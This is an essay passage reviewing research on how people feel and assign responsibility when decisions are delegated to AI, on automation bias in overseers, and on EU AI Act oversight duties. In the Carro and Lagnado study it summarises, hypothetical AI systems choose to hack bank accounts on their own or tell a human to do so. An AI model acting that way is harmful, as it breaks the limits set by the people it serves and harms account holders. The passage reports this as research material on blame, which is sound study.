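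Malter and her colleagues explain in SPSP's *What Happens When You Just Follow Orders* that it made no difference which option participants had chosen or received. When they asked participants why they felt as they did, some gave answers like "I should have pushed back on the CEO". Someone under orders can imagine that objecting would have led to a better outcome, which may be harder to imagine for someone who weighed both options and chose one.

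When participants judged somebody else in the same position, the result reversed, and they thought the person who had made the decision was more culpable. In a 2020 poster, Malter and colleagues add that the effect on people's own feelings appeared among Democrats but not Republicans, and that they were still looking for the reason. The effect may therefore not hold for people in general.

Experiments with real orders suggest the opposite. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard had volunteers decide whether to shock another person, sometimes freely and sometimes under orders. The volunteers said they felt less responsible when they were obeying, according to PBS's *How the Nazis defense of just following orders plays out*. Discover's *What Happens in Our Brain When We're Given Questionable Orders?* reports that researchers in Brussels found that orders weakened people's sense of controlling their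 own actions, as much in civilians as in officer cadets.

The results may differ because Haggard's volunteers described what it was like to act, whereas Malter's participants looked back on a death. A person can feel that an act is hardly her own while doing it and still wish later that she had refused. But Malter's participants also only imagined what they had done, and people may misjudge how they would feel. In Behavioral Scientist's *"Just Following Orders" Doesn't Let You Off the Hook Psychologically*, Malter said that a study of parents who had actually had to choose between online and classroom schooling was giving the same results, but was not yet ready to publish.

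Nobody in these experiments delegated anything to a machine, so the results apply more to the nurse who had to work with the sepsis system than to the manager who approved it. If Malter and colleagues are right, other people will expect the manager to feel worse than the nurse about the patient's death, but the nurse may blame herself more because she can imagine having called a doctor despite the low score.

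### How others assign the blame

Several recent studies suggest that people assign more responsibility to a human whose partner is a machine. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with a total of 1,801 people. Participants imagined a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants, but did not establish which member had made it. Participants rated the human's responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100.

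The human's score was 7 to 14 points higher when the other team member was an AI rather than a colleague. In the last experiment, people gave an employee called Jo 64 points if Jo worked with an AI and 55 if Jo worked with another person. Those who imagined being in the team gave themselves 56 points with an AI and 45 with a colleague. They judged themselves a little less harshly than others judged Jo, but they did not shift the blame onto the AI.

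Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose than a colleague, and this perception statistically accounted for somewhat less than half of the effect in the experiment that measured it. How much of a mind they thought the AI had did not explain the result.

The researchers' view that participants had no reason to depart from an even split seems too strong. If responsibility includes having to explain what happened and make amends, the human has more of it because the AI can do neither. The sliders also made participants divide responsibility between the human and the AI, so any responsibility they didn't assign to the AI went to the human. The results don't establish that working with an AI makes people more responsible than working alone would.

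Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found a similar pattern in seven experiments with 2,668 people. They described to participants a car that injures a pedestrian while carrying somebody who has no control over it. Participants held the owner of a driverless car and the passenger in a driverless taxi more responsible than the passenger in an ordinary taxi. The result held in China and South Korea, and whether participants imagined themselves or somebody else in the car. Zhai and colleagues attributed the difference to participants' belief that users of driverless cars were better placed to foresee what might happen. Participants did not think these users had more control.

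That helps explain why some people would judge Story's blameless Tesla user harshly. It is less clear that they would be right, because a passenger in an ordinary taxi can also foresee that drivers sometimes hit people.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports that participants did not always judge the human more harshly than the AI. Participants in Britain and the United States read stories in which someone's bank account is hacked, and rated how much each party caused the loss and how much it was to blame. The table gives average blame out of 100 from two of the five studies, each with about 160 participants.

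| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

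When either the human or the AI hacked the accounts without being told to, people blamed the one who did it more. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or obeyed it. The human also got more blame than the AI for doing the same thing. The blame scores for choosing to hack were 94 for the human and 74 for the AI, and the scores for ordering the hacking were 87 and 57.

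In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI, which had either ignored its security tests or never run them. Participants thought the developer had contributed a great deal to the loss, and they lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. They seem to have thought that one person's responsibility shrinks when others share it, at least among humans, which Kiener and Zimmerman deny.

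Earlier evidence was also mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving vehicles more than the humans involved, and another in which they blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision on a farm.

### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Zhai and colleagues compared people who relied on a machine with people who relied on a human driver, who can take most of the blame. A person who relies on a machine might be blamed more than a taxi passenger but less than if she had been driving.

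This doesn't reconcile Feier and colleagues with Nyilasy and colleagues, since both compared machines with people. But their participants judged different cases. In the puzzle experiment, people said how they would treat a decider whose algorithm had given a wrong answer, so they knew the algorithm had made the mistake. At the imaginary bank, nobody knew who had made it. People may forgive the human when the machine has clearly gone wrong by itself, but suspect the human when the cause is uncertain. Carro and Lagnado's results fit this explanation, because their participants blamed the AI more than the human when it hacked the accounts without being told to. The explanation is still a guess, but researchers could test it by repeating the bank experiment and telling some participants that the AI made the mistake.

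Timing may explain why people seem eager to delegate yet accept responsibility afterwards. Hüholt and Szech's participants handed over the decision knowing they would never learn the result, and Köbis and colleagues' participants never met anyone they had cheated. But Malter and colleagues told people about deaths and then asked how they felt. Delegating may make a decision easier without helping people live with its consequences. No experiment has yet followed the same people from the decision to a serious harm, so this too is only a plausible reading.

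Vague instructions seem to both encourage cheating and reduce blame. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can state a goal and leave the rest to the machine. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, the user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when she named only the goal. Her goal was innocent, however. If participants had learned that she was hoping for a crime and deliberately avoided mentioning it, they might well have blamed her as much as if she had ordered it. A court or an inquiry would have good reason to ask what the user expected as well as what she wrote.

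### From small stakes to a real death

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls, and a wrong answer in the puzzle experiment cost somebody a small bonus. Small stakes are good enough for studying temptation, and Köbis and colleagues point out that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts behaviour such as fare-dodging. But small stakes are a poor guide to guilt about a death. Hardly anyone feels that kind of guilt over 25 cents, so an experiment like this could not detect relief from it.

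The donation experiment came closer, because the money really could protect children, but neither option harmed anybody. The studies that did involve a death or a serious injury asked people to imagine it. Participants may have said they would feel terrible because they thought a decent person should. Somebody who has approved a real system also faces things that an online participant does not, such as a lawyer who advises her to say nothing, or a victim's family that wants to meet her.

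The people in the cheating experiments also had different motives from the hospital manager. They could profit when the machine cheated for them, and a vague instruction helped them avoid admitting it. The manager wanted the system to be accurate. If she feels little after the patient's death, she may be avoiding something painful, but she may also have understood correctly that she did nothing wrong. The experiments are more relevant to the officials behind Robodebt, who had warnings they would have preferred not to hear.

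Malter and colleagues' measure of culpability is also hard to interpret because it combines how responsible, guilty and regretful people feel. The difference between guilt and regret matters in the manager's case. If she deeply regretted the death but felt no guilt, she might get the same middling score as someone who felt some of each. None of these experiments measured agent-regret separately. To do so, researchers would have to ask whether people wished they had not been the one to approve the system and whether they wanted to make amends themselves, then compare their answers with those of colleagues who only heard about the death.

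The best study would follow people who approve AI systems in their ordinary work. Researchers could question them when they sign the approval and again after a serious incident, and do the same with managers who approve procedures that staff carry out by hand. Few hospitals would have enough fatal incidents to study alone, so the study would need many hospitals and several years.

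## Whether feeling responsible makes people check more carefully

Even if the hospital manager has nothing to feel guilty about, her regret might be useful. If she and the nurse dread another death, they may watch the sepsis system more closely, and the next patient with an unusual infection may live. This hope depends on four steps:

1. The overseer expects to regret it if the system harms somebody.
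2. She therefore pays more attention to its output.
3. By paying attention, she catches errors that she would otherwise have missed.
4. She corrects enough of them, soon enough, that fewer people come to harm.

Evidence that expected regret changes behaviour comes mostly from research on health. *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) combined 81 studies and found a modest correlation (0.29) between the regret people anticipated and health behaviour such as vaccination. This may not mean that anticipated regret changes behaviour, because someone who already takes vaccination seriously will both expect to regret missing it and get vaccinated. O'Carroll and colleagues (2016) asked people in Scotland how much they would regret not registering as organ donors, and the question did not lead more of them to register.

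Researchers who study automation have usually started with accountability instead, telling people that they will have to justify their performance and then counting their errors. These experiments show whether accountability improves checking, but not what the participants felt. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. No experiment seems to have followed overseers from the regret they expect to the harm that results.

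### Students on simulated flights

The early experiments used a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students who each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the plane passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the map and gauges were always right.

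The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave a wrong instruction on another six events, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Psychologists call missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

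Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a similar task in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. They told some students beforehand that they would have to justify their overall performance. Others had to justify the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses or how well they tracked the target. A further group had nothing to justify. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors.

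People seem to check what they expect to be asked about. This matters for real overseers because an employer who reviews how many cases each of them clears in an hour is holding them accountable for speed.

Accountability may work better against some errors than others. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish people who never look at the evidence against a machine's advice from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. They associate the first group with negligence, and a stronger sense of responsibility might well make those people check. The second group trust the machine more than their own judgement. A nurse in this group may see that a patient looks ill and still follow the machine's score because she cares about getting it right.

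### Pilots who already felt accountable

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in modern cockpits and made some of them accountable for their performance. Unlike the students, the pilots who were made accountable did not perform significantly differently from the rest. But when the researchers looked back at the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

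This is the most direct evidence that people who feel more responsible also check more carefully. It doesn't establish that the feeling caused the checking, because a careful pilot might be more likely to do both. The researchers' instructions may have made no difference because airline pilots already answer for the lives of their passengers, and an interview after a simulated flight adds little to that. Students taking part for course credit have more room to improve.

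Later experiments are few and small. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, asked 52 students to identify combatants using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation. He had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with their partner, but not significantly in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions. Accountability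 may change what people do without changing how they feel, though being prepared to justify a decision is not quite the same as feeling responsible for it. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. His participants played only one game, while a nurse may watch the same system for years.

### People who oversee newer AI systems

More recent studies suggest that effort and motivation still affect how carefully people check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took extra effort, and when they already had a better opinion of AI.

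People may check more carefully when they have something at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the participants who showed the bias were online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. But the experts also knew more about the task, so these studies cannot separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of knowing what to look for.

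Knowing what to look for seems to be the harder problem with software agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who read an agent's long record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in its work but missed defects with no visible sign, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed those defects. Feeling guilty would not have helped them much, because they believed they had checked.

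Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out the conditions under which an overseer can be morally responsible for reducing a risk. She must have causal power, meaning she can change what happens; epistemic access, meaning she understands the situation well enough; and enough self-control to act on her own judgement. The nurse lacks causal power if doctors ignore her calls, epistemic access if nobody has told her when scores go wrong, and perhaps self-control at the end of a double shift.

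On this account, an overseer is effective only if she meets all these conditions and also has fitting intentions. Feeling responsible could help with her intentions, but it cannot give her authority or information that her employer has withheld. Kiener would add that she may still owe the family an answer even without that authority or information.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how limiting an overseer's choices affects her sense of responsibility. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for others an AI had greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available, except in the last emergency, when every action led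 to a crash.

Participants who had only one action to choose felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also made the best decisions in the earlier rounds. Having six choices instead of two made no significant difference to either result.

So people performed best when they felt least responsible, but only because a perfect AI had already made the decision for them. A real AI will sometimes leave only the wrong action, and the overseer can then help only by refusing it. Participants seldom refused, although they had little reason to in this experiment. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn against adding a pointless option to make the overseer feel that she has a meaningful choice.

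An overseer who catches errors may still not reduce harm, because she can also introduce her own. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI would have done alone. The results varied a lot, and the overseer in a hospital may have a duty to be there regardless of the average. But the finding means we can't assume that adding a conscientious person will make a system safer.

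### An invented day of 200 recommendations

A sense of responsibility can't give an overseer more time to check. Suppose an overseer at an insurance company receives 200 recommendations a day from an AI system, and four of them are wrong. Suppose also that she catches half the errors when she spends three minutes on each recommendation, but only a tenth when she spends 15 seconds.

| Time per recommendation | Total time | Errors caught per day | Errors missed per day |
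|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 10 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 15 seconds | 50 minutes | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Her employer has given her an hour for this work. One evening she learns that a family lost their home because of a claim she wrongly let through, and she resolves to be more careful. However bad she feels, she does not have the ten hours it would take to spend three minutes on each of the 200 recommendations. If she works for eight hours without a break, she can check 160 and must approve the other 40 unread. On average she will catch 1.6 errors and miss 2.4, and she will do none of her other work.

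Her employer has better options. Suppose the system can identify 50 doubtful cases that contain three of the four errors. She could spend three minutes on each and catch 1.5 errors in two and a half hours, almost as many as in the exhausting day. The employer could also hire another overseer, send her fewer cases or stop using the system.

The figures are invented, but real checking also depends on effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written financial summaries. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups in the original documents, 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. People may improve faster or slower, but they too need time to look at the evidence.

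Jovchevski and colleagues therefore don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. They apply this to the Israeli officers who reportedly spent seconds on each name that Lavender suggested. If the officers had no time to verify a name, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than to the officers' bias. The insurance overseer's case is similar. She might be negligent if she spent her hour on her phone, but if she used the hour well, the employer who allowed her only that long is more to blame.

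### When people feel too responsible

Someone afraid of making a mistake may protect herself instead of the people she is meant to protect. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert et al., 2005) reports a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Ninety-three per cent said they practised defensive medicine, for instance by ordering unnecessary tests. Doctors who wanted the law changed had a reason to say this, and fear of being sued is different from concern for patients. But a nurse who dreads another death could behave in much the same way. If she calls a doctor to every patient with a low score, she will catch the unusual infection, but the doctor will be slower to reach patients who need help more.

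Overseers may also say what their superiors want to hear. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that accountable people often work harder and decide better, but that guessing at someone else's preferences can make their decisions worse. An overseer may find it safer to agree with the system if her manager admires it, and may override it too often if her manager distrusts it.

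In Skitka's flight experiment, students with the automated aid responded correctly to about 89 out of 100 events, despite their omission and commission errors, while students without it managed about 84. An overseer who ignored the aid to be safe would have avoided its mistakes but made more of her own. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake stop following it even though it still does better than they do. The manager's nurses might do this after the patient's death, and a few weeks of distrust could lead to more deaths than the original error.

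Clinicians who make a serious error are often distressed by it. Albert Wu called them "second victims" in 2000, the patient being the first. In *The Emotional Impact of Medical Errors on Practicing Physicians in the United States and Canada* (2007), Waterman and colleagues surveyed 3,171 doctors about their errors. Sixty-one per cent reported more anxiety about future errors, 44 per cent had lost confidence and 42 per cent had trouble sleeping. Some patients' relatives reasonably object to the term "second victim" because it makes the error sound like something that simply happened to the clinician.

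This distress might make patients less safe. *Association of Perceived Medical Errors With Resident Distress and Empathy* (West et al., 2006) followed 184 trainee doctors. Those who reported a major error were more burnt out afterwards, and those with more burnout were more likely to report an error in the next three months. The doctors reported their own errors, so the distressed ones may only have judged themselves more harshly. If the pattern is real, though, a hospital that leaves a nurse to cope with her guilt alone makes another mistake more likely.

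### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, who supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer, who uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

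- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt

In another experiment with simulated flights, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors (following a bad instruction) but not their omission errors (failing to notice that an instruction was missing). A low sepsis score risks an omission error because no alarm sounds.

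Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. In the same flight experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. But the pairs watched the flight together, and two people who cannot see each other's answers may do better.

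Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately.

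Neither article requires the overseer to feel anything or places a duty on her personally. Both deal mainly with what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They set no minimum time for each decision, though a regulator could reasonably argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the job. An employer that gave the insurance overseer an hour for ten hours' work would find it hard to show that it had supported her.

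These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who is entitled to public benefits. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The sepsis system would probably be in this group.

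Systems already in use by then are covered only if their designs later change significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that installs a sepsis system in 2027 and never changes it might therefore never have to meet the new standard. The regulation also weakened organisations' existing duty to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support their staff's learning instead. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not help the colonel's lieutenant.

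### Practices meant to keep responsibility felt

The simplest practice is to make a named person sign for each decision. The flight experiments offer some support for this if the overseer knows beforehand that she will have to justify her accuracy. Wilkins cites a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability usually works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know the views of the person they will answer to. An overseer who signs for her own manager usually knows those views well. The pilots' results suggest that a signature may add little for professionals who already feel responsible. The case of the officer who called himself "a stamp of approval" shows that a signature can also mean little when thousands are required.

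An authoriser's signature may be more useful than an overseer's. The manager could sign a statement of how many scores each nurse will review, how long this should take and what share of errors the hospital expects her to miss. No experiment has tested this, but it would make someone accountable for the workload as well as for the individual decisions.

Contact with the people affected is supposed to stop an overseer from seeing them as rows in a list. At a conference in 2008, the radiologist Yehonatan Turner and his colleagues presented a study in which they attached patients' photographs to their scans. Three months later, they showed the same radiologists 81 of the scans without the photographs. The radiologists failed to report about 80 per cent of the unexpected abnormalities they had reported the first time. This figure probably overstates the photographs' effect, because the researchers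 had picked scans in which the radiologists had already found something. Some of those findings would probably have gone unreported at a second reading even with a photograph.

Meeting a family after a death may be right because they are owed an explanation, whether or not it improves anyone's checking. If a hospital arranges the meeting to teach the nurse a lesson, it uses the family's grief as a training exercise and may leave her more distressed and defensive.

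Reviews without blame have better support, though the evidence is mostly about people's willingness to report errors. In *Learning from Mistakes is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led teams to have fewer errors, but they had more on record. She attributed this to nurses in those units being less afraid to report them. A hospital can't correct errors it never hears about, but the study did not show that patients in the more open units came to less harm.

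A review can avoid blame and still ask who decided what. If the manager asks the nurse only why she trusted the low score, she will feel blamed however kindly the manager asks. The manager should first ask how many patients she was watching and who set that number, so that she does not become a scapegoat.

Designers can also slow the overseer down. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend prompting her to reflect before she accepts a recommendation and showing her information that counts against it. They expect this to reduce automation bias, and the measures are aimed at both people who trust the machine too much and people who don't look. But a prompt that added 15 seconds to each of the insurance overseer's 200 cases would take up 50 minutes of her hour.

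A hospital could test whichever practice it chooses. *READY or Not* treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or at least to state as an assumption. The manager could add invented patients with known errors to the nurses' training sessions and count how many errors the nurses catch at different speeds, with and without photographs or a signature. If they catch only one in ten at the speed the ward requires, she will know before another patient dies that she needs more nurses, fewer scores to check or a different system.
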